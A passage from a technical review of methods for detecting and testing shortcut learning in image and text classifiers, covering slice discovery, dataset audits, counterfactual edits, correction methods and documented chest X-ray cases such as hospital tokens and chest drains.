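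A yes/no label also omits how confident the labelling model was, which *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes into account. A language model proposes possible causes of failure, such as "bicycle at night", and a model of images and text scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the description. The method then checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. One version requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with a p-value below 0.05. Another fits straight lines to small windows of the sorted scores and keeps the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

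On a new benchmark of object detection errors, the method had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. However, it picks the steepest of many windows, some with as few as five objects, so it can easily find a slope by chance. A p-value limit of 0.05 for each description would also allow many false positives if the language model proposed many descriptions.

Medical images often come with a written report, which may mention things that no database field records. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, use these reports along with the images and their technical metadata. They extend Domino to cluster chest X-rays by all three sources, then compare the words attached to each error cluster with those attached to correctly classified X-rays of the same class:

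distinctiveness of a word = mean weight in the error cluster − mean weight in the correct cases

The weight, called TF-IDF, is high for words that appear often in one document but rarely in the collection. Comparing cases within a class avoids just finding words that describe the disease.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit trained classifiers with planted faults on sets of 1,000 X-rays and repeated each experiment 100 times. In one experiment, they set the correlation between medical devices and the absence of a collapsed lung to 0.7. The most distinctive words consistently concerned devices, such as "tube" and "line". Clusters based on images and metadata had a Precision@10 of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for images alone and 0.47 for a baseline that treated all errors as one group.

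The advantage depended on whether the metadata recorded the relevant attribute. When the fault concerned side-view X-rays, metadata alone reached 0.91, because it records the view. When the researchers planted wrong labels among front-view X-rays, metadata alone reached only 0.36, and more than half of its runs produced no valid cluster. The word "portable" consistently stood out in that experiment. Portable machines usually take front views, so the word was associated with the errors even though it doesn't refer to the attribute the researchers had manipulated.

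### Auditing a dataset before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for identifying potential shortcuts before training a classifier. It gives each attribute two scores. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the class label, adjusted for chance and the number of categories. Detectability is how well a separate model can recover the attribute from the input, also measured by mutual information. A likely shortcut scores high on both, because a classifier cannot use information that is absent from the input and gains nothing from information unrelated to the label.

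A model can sometimes predict an attribute from the disease itself. If most patients with a tumour are old, for example, it could guess age by recognising the tumour. When the class affects the image in this way, G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict the attribute within each class.

Drenkow and colleagues applied it to a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, classified as malignant or benign. They excluded images with missing attributes.

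| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe the image rather than the patient. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that image size may be a proxy for the camera or clinic. They resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, but the original size was still detectable, so other traces of it must have remained.

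Utility scores are hard to interpret, and Drenkow and colleagues warn against comparing them between datasets. To estimate how large a drop in performance a score could indicate, they added an easily detectable artificial mark to the images and varied how closely it followed the label. They trained classifiers on these images and tested them on images where the mark pointed to the wrong class. When the mark had about the same utility as year or image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because a real attribute may be harder to detect and its link with the label may not reverse.

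G-AUDIT relates attributes to labels, so it cannot show that a classifier has learned a shortcut or that an attribute explains its outliers. A legitimate sign of disease would also score highly on both measures. The audit can still suggest what to look for in the outliers. If a classifier relied on the year, the outliers among malignant lesions should come disproportionately from years in which most photographs showed benign ones, and vice versa for benign lesions. The audit may also miss a cue that affects only a small part of the data, such as a tag on some of the pictures in one of many classes, because such a cue is of little use for predicting the labels overall.

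### Correlating units and image regions

Correlation can also link a known attribute to parts of a network. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues train a small additional network that re-expresses an embedding using many units, only a few of which are active at once. They correlate each unit's activity with a yes/no record of the spurious feature and silence the 1% of units with the highest correlations. On skin lesions, where coloured bandages mostly accompanied benign cases, this raised worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9% with 25 labelled images per group. The method ranks units for an attribute that the analyst already suspects, rather than ranking attributes as possible causes of the outliers.

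OSCAR compares where different models find their evidence. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, train or obtain three models:

- the model under audit, which may use an attribute such as sex as a shortcut;
- a baseline for the same task, trained on data in which the attribute is balanced across the classes;
- a model that predicts the attribute itself.

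One way to check whether a model uses sex as a shortcut is to compare its attribution maps with those of a model that predicts sex. Each model's map for each test image is divided into regions, which are ranked by importance. The median rank of each region across all the images gives one profile per model. If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its profile should resemble that of the model that predicts sex.

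Some resemblance is likely anyway, since both models may focus on the middle of a face. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the baseline's profile can explain:

partial correlation = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √[(1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²)]

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between the audited model and the attribute model, and *r*₂ and *r*₃ are their correlations with the baseline. If these are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.76. If *r*₁ were only 0.2, the partial correlation would be zero, because the baseline would account for all the resemblance.

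Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In each case, they trained the audited model on data where sex almost always matched the class. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added training examples in which sex and class did not match, the correlation fell towards zero for chest X-rays and became negative for faces.

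A test of the networks' embeddings did not show this change. For one type of network trained on faces, a simple classifier could recover sex from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.98 after biased training and 0.97 after balanced training, although worst-group accuracy was much higher after balanced training. Being able to recover an attribute from the embeddings therefore does not show that the network uses it for its decisions, which is also a reason for caution about G-AUDIT's detectability score.

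Achara and colleagues shuffled the regions 10,000 times to assess significance. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks, and shuffling them independently ignores this, so the p-values are probably too small. The correlations declined as the training data became more balanced, which is better evidence that OSCAR measures reliance on the attribute. The method requires roughly aligned images, so that each region shows the same part of the face or body in every image.

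OSCAR correlates regions of the image, and its result describes the whole dataset, so it does not identify which examples are outliers or what they share. It could also miss a shortcut that affects only some examples. The source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so it would hardly affect a median over all of them. Achara and colleagues suggest combining OSCAR with methods that first divide the data into slices.

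## Testing whether a correlated attribute is the cause

An attribute that is much more common among the outliers is only a suspect, because several other explanations can produce the same association. To conclude that a model's reliance on attribute A produced the outlier group, an analyst needs four premises:

1. The outliers have A more often than other members of their class do.
2. A is not merely a proxy, an attribute that goes with the outliers only because it goes with the real factor.
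3. The model can detect A in the input.
4. Changing A while holding everything else fixed changes the model's decision.

The first premise fails if the association arose by chance. The third fails if A leaves no trace in the input. For example, a patient's insurer appears in the records but not on the X-ray, although something correlated with the insurer might appear there.

The fourth premise is the most important, because a model whose decision changes with A must be able to detect A. But the premise must hold for the outliers, and the effect must be large enough to explain why they are outliers. If they score 3 points below the rest of their class and changing A raises their scores by 0.2, A explains at most a small part of the gap. Even a large effect shows only that the model uses A. Whether A is spurious still depends on the task and where the model is used, as with the snow behind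 the wolf.

### When the attribute is only a proxy

Suppose a network detects a lung disease on X-rays from two hospitals, North and South. In its training data, most patients with the disease came from South and most healthy ones from North, so the network has learned to treat North's images as healthy. Both hospitals have portable and fixed scanners. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients who have the disease.

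| Hospital | Scanner | X-rays | Outliers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | portable | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| North | fixed | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| South | portable | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| South | fixed | 720 | 36 | 5% |
| Both | portable | 260 | 57 | 21.9% |
| Both | fixed | 740 | 48 | 6.5% |

Overall, portable X-rays are 3.4 times as likely to be outliers as fixed ones, but within each hospital the two types have the same outlier rate. The overall difference arises only because 31% of portable X-rays come from North, compared with 3% of fixed ones. North's outlier rate is 12 times South's for either type of scanner, so the scanner doesn't explain the difference between hospitals.

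Dividing the data like this is called stratification, and it works only if one attribute varies while the other stays the same. If North had only portable scanners and South only fixed ones, no analysis of these X-rays could separate the effect of the scanner from that of the hospital. Someone would have to take portable X-rays at South to tell the two effects apart.

Stratification can also hide a real cause. A hospital can affect the network's output only through the image, perhaps through a metal marker that North's staff place beside the patient. If the analyst compared only X-rays with the same marker, the difference between the hospitals would disappear, even though North's use of the marker caused it. The analyst should therefore stratify by factors that might influence both A and the outliers, but not by the steps through which A affects them.

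### Selection effects and unrecorded factors

How examples enter a dataset can create an association where none existed. In the table, South's portable and fixed scanners have the same outlier rate. Suppose South compiles a collection for review that includes all 180 portable X-rays, but only the fixed-scanner X-rays that a radiologist queried, which are the 36 outliers and 84 others. In this collection, 30% of fixed-scanner X-rays are outliers, compared with 5% of portable ones. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* attributes all correlations created by data collection to some form of selection bias, in which the sample is not a random draw from the world.

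Stratification also requires a record of the factor that causes the outliers. If nobody had recorded the hospital, the analyst would have blamed the scanner. The strength of the association limits what a hidden factor could explain. To produce a risk ratio of 3.4 on its own, the factor must be at least 3.4 times as common among portable X-rays as among fixed ones, and it must raise the outlier rate at least 3.4 times. For the background in Waterbirds, where the blur test gave risk ratios of 9.7 and 19.9, both minimums rise to those values. This helps rule out weaker hidden factors, but it offers little protection in a dataset where two cues nearly always occur together.

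Delzer and Bender found unrecorded factors by accident. They sampled tissue images from two hospitals so that each hospital's colour cast would correlate with the presence or absence of cancer. A few images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and in the sample all of these showed healthy tissue. SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, then grouped images by the bar instead of the colour cast. The researchers had also paired gender with blond hair in photographs of celebrities, but SpRAy grouped those images by background colour instead of gender. The data had no labels for the bar or the background colour, so checking for correlations with recorded attributes could not have found either.

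### Encoding an attribute and using it

A network can hold information about an attribute without using it to make predictions. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, examined this in networks that read chest X-rays. They froze a network trained to detect fluid around the lungs and trained a linear model to predict the patient's age from its last embedding. The linear model was off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age, so the embedding contained some information about age. The networks' performance also varied with age, by about 11% to 22% per decade of life, but this variation could be unrelated to the age information in the embedding.

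Shortcut testing changes how much a network encodes the attribute and checks whether its behaviour changes too:

1. Add a second output that predicts age from the same embedding.
2. During training, scale the influence of this output on the shared layers. A positive scale makes them encode more about age, and a negative one makes them encode less.
3. Train networks at 25 different scales, five times each.
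4. For each of the 125 networks, measure the error in recovering age from the embedding and the unevenness of its performance across ages.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the two.

A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because it means networks that encode age more accurately perform less evenly. Brown and colleagues also dropped patients from the training data to strengthen or remove the link between age and fluid. They then applied the test to a network that recognises acne among other skin conditions.

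| Task and training data | Gap in mean age between classes | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid, link removed | close to 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

How well a network encodes age is a poor guide to whether age affects its decisions. The clearest evidence comes from networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Their performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade if they were trained on the balanced data, but by 47% if they were trained on the biased data.

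Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is not the main reason for the acne network's uneven performance, even though age is strongly correlated with acne and the network encodes age. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the correlation of −0.18 is almost as strong as the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, and the p-value depends on how many networks the researchers trained. With enough networks, any nonzero correlation would become significant. As they acknowledge, the test doesn't measure how strong a shortcut is. It also becomes unreliable if the scaling doesn't vary the encoding over a wide range.

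Later work, including Achara and colleagues' experiments with faces, supports the distinction. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical image embeddings, notes that directions associated with bias may persist even after a projection meant to remove them. A remaining trace of an attribute therefore does not prove that a correction failed.

### Editing the input

The most direct test of the fourth premise is to change A in the input and run the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted a source tag onto a picture of a car. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues turned this into a measure in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Take the images that lack the cue and that the model assigns to some class other than the one the cue accompanies. Then add the cue to each:

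spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the cue's class

A model counted as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as free of the cue if it scored below 0.1 for every class and cue tested.

To explain an outlier group, the edit has to be made to the outliers themselves. Adding a cue that they lack and most of their class has, or removing one that they carry and the others lack, should move them back towards the rest if that cue is the cause.

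Text is easier to edit than photographs because an edit can consist of a few words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for cues and the edits. In its main task, a classifier predicts whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might serve as shortcuts, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, so the same check can run on any example.

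After the pipeline repaired faulty code and removed duplicates, 172 of the 625 proposed patterns remained. To qualify, a pattern needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 with some label, both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the highest scores, which combined odds ratio, coverage and precision. A language model then rewrote examples to remove each pattern without changing how the two sentences relate. They used the code to check that the pattern was gone and a second language model to check the meaning. A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

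Nine of the ten patterns passed the test for BERT and six passed for RoBERTa, two widely used language models. The results were the same in all three training runs. Rewriting examples so that the two sentences shared at most two words lowered the probability of "entails" by about 15 points. Removing negations lowered the probability of "contradicts" by about 8 points.

A strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava illustrate this with the pattern that had the highest odds ratio, 10.0, but failed the test for both networks. The pattern combines a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. It is a poor example because the average drop was 7.4 points, nearly the same as for negations, and the test had only 27 pairs of sentences. By the researchers' own calculation, the test had about a one in three chance of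 detecting the effect.

A larger worry is that some edits may have changed the correct answer. A person who checked 50 accepted edits for this task judged, on a strict reading, that five had done so. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a flawless classifier would lower its probability for "contradicts" by up to 10 points on average, as much as many of the measured drops. The comparison between networks partly addresses this worry, because the edits for three patterns that affected BERT barely changed RoBERTa's output. RoBERTa is the more accurate of the two, so its output should have changed more if those edits had changed the meaning.

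Film reviews provided a control. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" had odds ratios of about 5 with the reviewer's verdict, but removing them while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. None of the 13 testable patterns passed the test. BERT evidently relied on the remaining sentiment, which is what it is supposed to use for this task.

### The objection that edited inputs are unnatural

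An edited input may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary inputs. For example, a bird pasted onto a new background has an unnatural outline, and rewriting a sentence to remove a negation also changes its length and rhythm. Ravuru and Srivastava concede that an edit cannot hold every other property fixed. When several patterns occur in the same example, their method removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

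In a more extreme failure, an automatic edit can change the classifier's decision without altering any recognisable feature. Delzer and Bender describe how a search for the smallest change that flips a decision can end in an adversarial example, an image with a barely visible perturbation that resembles noise.

One reply is to make the edits more realistic. Delzer and Bender's method edits photographs with a generative model trained on similar images. It follows a smoothed copy of the classifier, which helps it avoid meaningless perturbations, and is meant to alter one feature at a time. But they trained the generative model on the same biased data as the classifier, so it may have learned the same association. If used to put a landbird on water, such a model might also give the bird webbed feet.

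A control edit is a simpler remedy. The experimenter replaces the land background with water in one copy of an image and with different land in another. Both copies have the same unnatural outline, so only the difference between the two effects is evidence about water. Testing a second model known not to use the cue serves the same purpose.

### Comparing matched cases

The objection does not apply if the analyst compares unedited examples that differ in A but are otherwise alike. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) did this in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, with 24,424 pedestrians in simulated street scenes. They scored a network from 0 to 1 on how closely the pixels it marked for each pedestrian overlapped the true region. Each pedestrian was one of several numbered 3D models. The network did markedly worse on models 9 and 23, and the authors wanted to know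 whether the appearance of those models was the reason.

For each pedestrian in the smaller of two sets, the method finds the most similar one in the other set. Similarity depends on five recorded attributes:

- distance from the car;
- share of the body in view;
- number of pixels;
- size of the surrounding box;
- horizontal position.

It discards pairs that are too far apart and averages the difference in score over the rest.

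Before matching, the network scored 0.16 to 0.18 lower on model 9 than on the four best models. After matching, the gap ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, so the low scores were mostly due to the difficult circumstances in which model 9 was shown. A developer would probably waste effort by generating more pictures of it. The gap for model 23 was 0.18 to 0.20 before matching and 0.22 to 0.24 after, so the way model 23 looks is a likely cause of its low scores.

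Gannamaneni and colleagues matched pedestrians of model 9 with similar pedestrians of model 4, one of the best models. The model 4 pedestrians that resembled a model 9 pedestrian scored only 0.41 on average, while the unmatched ones scored 0.60. This difference helped narrow the search, because it showed that whatever made model 9 look weak also affected model 4 in the same circumstances.

Matching, like stratification, cannot account for attributes nobody recorded. The study may also have a selection effect, because it left out pedestrians that the network missed completely. If the network often missed a particular 3D model, its results on that model would look better than they should. Despite the reference to counterfactuals in its title, the study did not change anything in the images. A matched comparison makes it less likely that A is only a proxy, but only an intervention can show what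 the network does when A alone is different.

### Explanations when nobody suspects the shortcut

Explanations such as attribution maps seem to avoid these difficulties, since they show what a model responded to without requiring anyone to name A first. To test how well this works, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on one of three planted cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They also trained normal networks that ignored the cues. The tasks were to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and tell dog breeds apart.

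When images contained the tag and the network relied on it, the maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with a similarity of 0.47 to 0.88 depending on the task and the method (1 is a perfect match). When a normal network received tagged images, the similarity was almost as high, at 0.41 to 0.81, so the tag stood out whether or not the network used it. For the blurred background, the methods were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

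Another kind of explanation measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a classifier's decision. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised no false alarms, but it found neither when they tested only other concepts.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They told some participants, but not others, about possible spurious cues. Uninformed participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without any, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The explanations made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. Among informed participants, only those who used the concept-based method rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

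*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task, and argues more hopefully that some may be effective even when the cue is unknown. Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery of the source tag and the aeroplane borders also shows that people sometimes find cues they had not suspected. In those cases, the cue was visible in the images they examined, and clustering had drawn attention to it. Part of Adebayo and colleagues' test was harder because it used images without the cue, where no map could highlight it. The false alarms are the more serious finding for diagnosis, because they mean that a highlighted tag still needs an intervention test before anyone blames it.

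### Correction as a test

If A is responsible, breaking its link with the label in the training data should shrink the outlier group. Several correction methods do this or something close to it:

- **Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight during training to groups on which the loss has been high. It needs strong regularisation, because a network could otherwise reduce the loss by memorising the small groups.
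- **Last-layer retraining** freezes everything except the final layer and retrains that layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight.
- **P-ClArC and RR-ClArC** look for a direction in an inner layer that represents A. P-ClArC removes the component along that direction, while RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to it.
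- **Counterfactual augmentation** edits images until the network changes its decision, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. The version in the study below is CFKD, short for Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation.

All except CFKD need to know which group at least some of the examples belong to.

Delzer and Bender compared these methods in nine experiments, eight of which used only 800 training images and 200 validation images. In four of these eight, 98% of each class followed the spurious correlation, which left two rare groups. In the other four, one class was split evenly between the two values of the spurious feature and 98% of the other class had the same value, which left one rare group. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The table gives the percentage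 accuracy, averaged over the four groups, when the methods had the true group labels. Its first four rows come from the experiments with two rare groups. The last row comes from Follicles, a naturally biased medical dataset with a weaker correlation.

| Task and spurious feature | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
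| Smiling; boldness of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle stage; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best in six of the nine experiments. Unlike the other methods, it had help from a network trained on unbiased data, which served as its teacher in place of a human expert. In another version of the tissue task, where only one group was rare, CFKD brought no improvement.

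If a correction for A fails, that is only weak evidence that A is not the cause. The background caused the errors on the squares by design, yet last-layer retraining gained only one point. The network had already memorised the 32 images available for retraining, so the loss was almost zero and the final layer hardly changed.

### Missing group labels and tiny validation sets

A developer who does not know the shortcut has no true group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy. The labels were usable for only five of the nine datasets. They were almost perfect for the squares. For smiling faces, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling people in the group with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. It could not separate men from women in the hair-colour task.

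Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, probably because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers had to outline clusters by hand on plots after trying many settings and network layers. They also knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who did not could have reproduced their results.

Choosing between corrected models was also difficult because, with two validation images in a group, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that classifies half of all conflicting images correctly has a one in 16 chance of getting all four validation images from two such groups right, so about three of 50 unrelated models of this quality would look perfect by luck. In one version of the hair-colour task, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC was applied at the first layer, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth. On the squares,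 RR-ClArC reached 86.8% with SpRAy's labels but only 79.6% with the true ones, and better labels are unlikely to have caused the worse result.

These problems limit what we can learn about the cause from a correction. If the outcome depends on which of several near-identical models the developer happens to select, a change of a few points does not show whether A is the cause.

### Why a successful correction is not proof

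A correction can improve accuracy even when it targets the wrong thing. P-ClArC raised average group accuracy on the smiling task from 51.3% to 64.6% using SpRAy's poor labels, and the true labels gave almost the same result. Retraining after Kumar's blur test improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even though nearly two-thirds of the flagged images were false alarms.

Ravuru and Srivastava report a similar result for a classifier of toxic comments, where the groups are defined by the identities that comments mention, such as religion or race. They compared the patterns found by their method, UNMASK, with a plain list of words associated with toxicity, which contained only insults and none of the identities. One correction method trains the classifier alongside a simple model that sees only the suspected cues. With this method, using the insults as cues raised worst-group accuracy from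 59.0% to 69.3%, while using the UNMASK patterns, which covered most of the identities, raised it to only 66.0%. An analyst who judged the two explanations only by these gains would have chosen the insults, although they are less relevant to the groups.

Proxies cause the same confusion. Suppose that in the hospital example 10% of the patients with the disease and 90% of the healthy patients came from North, and each hospital used its scanners in the same proportions for both classes. Reweighting the data so that half of each class had portable X-rays would raise North's share of the patients with the disease from 10% to about 17%. Because conflicting examples would be two-thirds more common, the network would probably improve, even though it had never used the scanner.

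A control correction can rule out some of these explanations. The analyst shuffles the values of A within each class, which preserves group sizes but makes group membership random, and repeats the procedure. If the outlier group shrinks just as much, the benefit came from the extra training or the regularisation. This control does not rule out that A is a proxy for the real factor, because shuffling would break that link too.

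A network may also use several shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that suppressing one can strengthen another. The worked example from the section on groups of outputs shows how this can happen if each image has two equally large spurious features, each aligned with the label 95% of the time and otherwise independent. The least-squares solution draws 0.25 of an aligned example's score from the core feature and 0.35 from each spurious one. Positive examples that conflict only on the second spurious feature score 0.25 on average, which is on the correct side of zero.

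If the analyst balances the data on the first feature, its contribution falls to zero, but the second feature's contribution rises from 0.35 to 0.51. The core contribution rises only to 0.36, so the same examples now score −0.15 and are misclassified. The correction has removed the first shortcut but created errors in a group that the network had mostly classified correctly. Accuracy measured over the groups of the first feature might not reveal these errors, so the analyst has to search the corrected model for outlier groups again.

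## Documented cases in medical imaging and language models

Chest X-rays provide the best-known examples of shortcuts that nobody introduced deliberately, and researchers have traced several of them from odd results to a likely cause. In most work on language models, researchers instead choose a cue and test whether it changes a model's behaviour.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and held out X-rays from Indiana University as an external test set. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

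The first sign of a shortcut was that a network trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. In the combined data, most pairs of a positive and a negative case consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and the network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. At Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815.

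A second network, trained to identify the hospital, misclassified only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Maps of the areas that contributed to its predictions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Differences in image processing or compression may have left traces across the whole image, so covering the token would probably not have removed the cue.

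To test whether a pneumonia network would use this information, the researchers varied how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
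| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The rise in the middle column is strong evidence that the networks used which hospital an image came from. Predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76 in the first and last rows and 0.5 in the balanced row. The harm at Indiana is less certain, because its data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the rows overlap.

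The experiment doesn't show which hospital-specific feature the networks used, because nobody edited the token or anything else in the images. Part of the difference between the hospitals came from labelling, since Mount Sinai's automatic labelling marked an X-ray as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

A similar cue existed inside Mount Sinai. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The records included the department but not the reason the images looked different. After inspecting images by hand, the researchers learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

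### Collapsed lungs and the chest drain

The chest-drain case began when a radiologist working with Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked at individual errors and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. The dataset did not record drains, so the radiologist labeled them in the test cases. The researchers could then compare the AUC for cases with a drain (0.94) and without one (0.77).

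Clustering could have raised the same suspicion, though someone would still have had to notice the drains. When the researchers clustered the embeddings of the collapsed-lung cases, drains appeared in 17% of a cluster with many errors and 84% of a cluster with few errors. The same procedure failed on limb X-rays, where metal hardware was about equally common in both clusters.

These results are correlations, and collapsed lungs without drains might just be harder to see. Kina and Petersen (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They selected training images so that 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. They then tested a standard network separately on cases that fit this pattern (aligned) and cases that did not (conflicting).

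The AUC was 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.226 on conflicting ones. In the conflicting cases, the network ranked a collapsed lung without a drain above an intact lung with one only 23% of the time. Difficult images alone would lower this figure towards 50%, not below it. Something that usually accompanies drains could still have contributed to this result, because the researchers selected images instead of editing drains in or out.

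Kina and Petersen describe the fault as one of calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Ordinary training fits the scores in each group to the share of that group's patients who have the disease. If that share is *p*, the odds that would apply in a group where half the patients have the disease are:

adjusted odds = predicted odds × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If the two classes are the same size, 75% of the training patients with drains have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without drains. For a patient with a drain and a predicted probability of 0.75, the adjustment reduces the odds from 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.5. It also raises a predicted probability of 0.25 for a patient without a drain to 0.5, so the drain no longer counts as evidence.

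The researchers fitted a separate correction to each group's validation data. This raised the AUC on conflicting cases to 0.73 and lowered the AUC on aligned cases to the same level, so the network did contain information about the lung itself. The correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The evidence for it is also limited, because the test set contained 100 images and most of the drain labels came from an automatic classifier with an AUC of 0.84.

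### Drains, cables and the gap between men and women

Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray classifiers performed differently for men and women even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used slice discovery to look for the reason. They trained networks to detect collapsed lungs in the NIH images and in CheXpert, a Stanford collection. They then clustered the embeddings of positive and negative cases separately and ranked the clusters by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label of 0 or 1.

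The best and worst clusters differed in how often drains appeared. In both collections, the networks gave higher confidence scores for a collapsed lung when there was a drain, for both sexes and whether or not the lung had collapsed. However, the paper describes the worst cluster of collapsed lungs as having more drains than average, when a drain shortcut should produce fewer. This may be a mistake in the paper, since the confidence scores fit a drain shortcut.

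Among CheXpert patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had chest drains. Among patients with a collapsed lung, about half of each sex had them. A network that treats drains as a sign of disease should therefore raise more false alarms for men. On CheXpert test data with drains at their natural frequency, the AUC differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). When the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

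Olesen and colleagues conclude that the drain shortcut causes much of the gap. Their result makes this likely, but balancing the test data is a form of stratification, so it would also remove the effect of anything that accompanies drains. A gap can also lose statistical significance without disappearing, especially in a small sample, and only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels.

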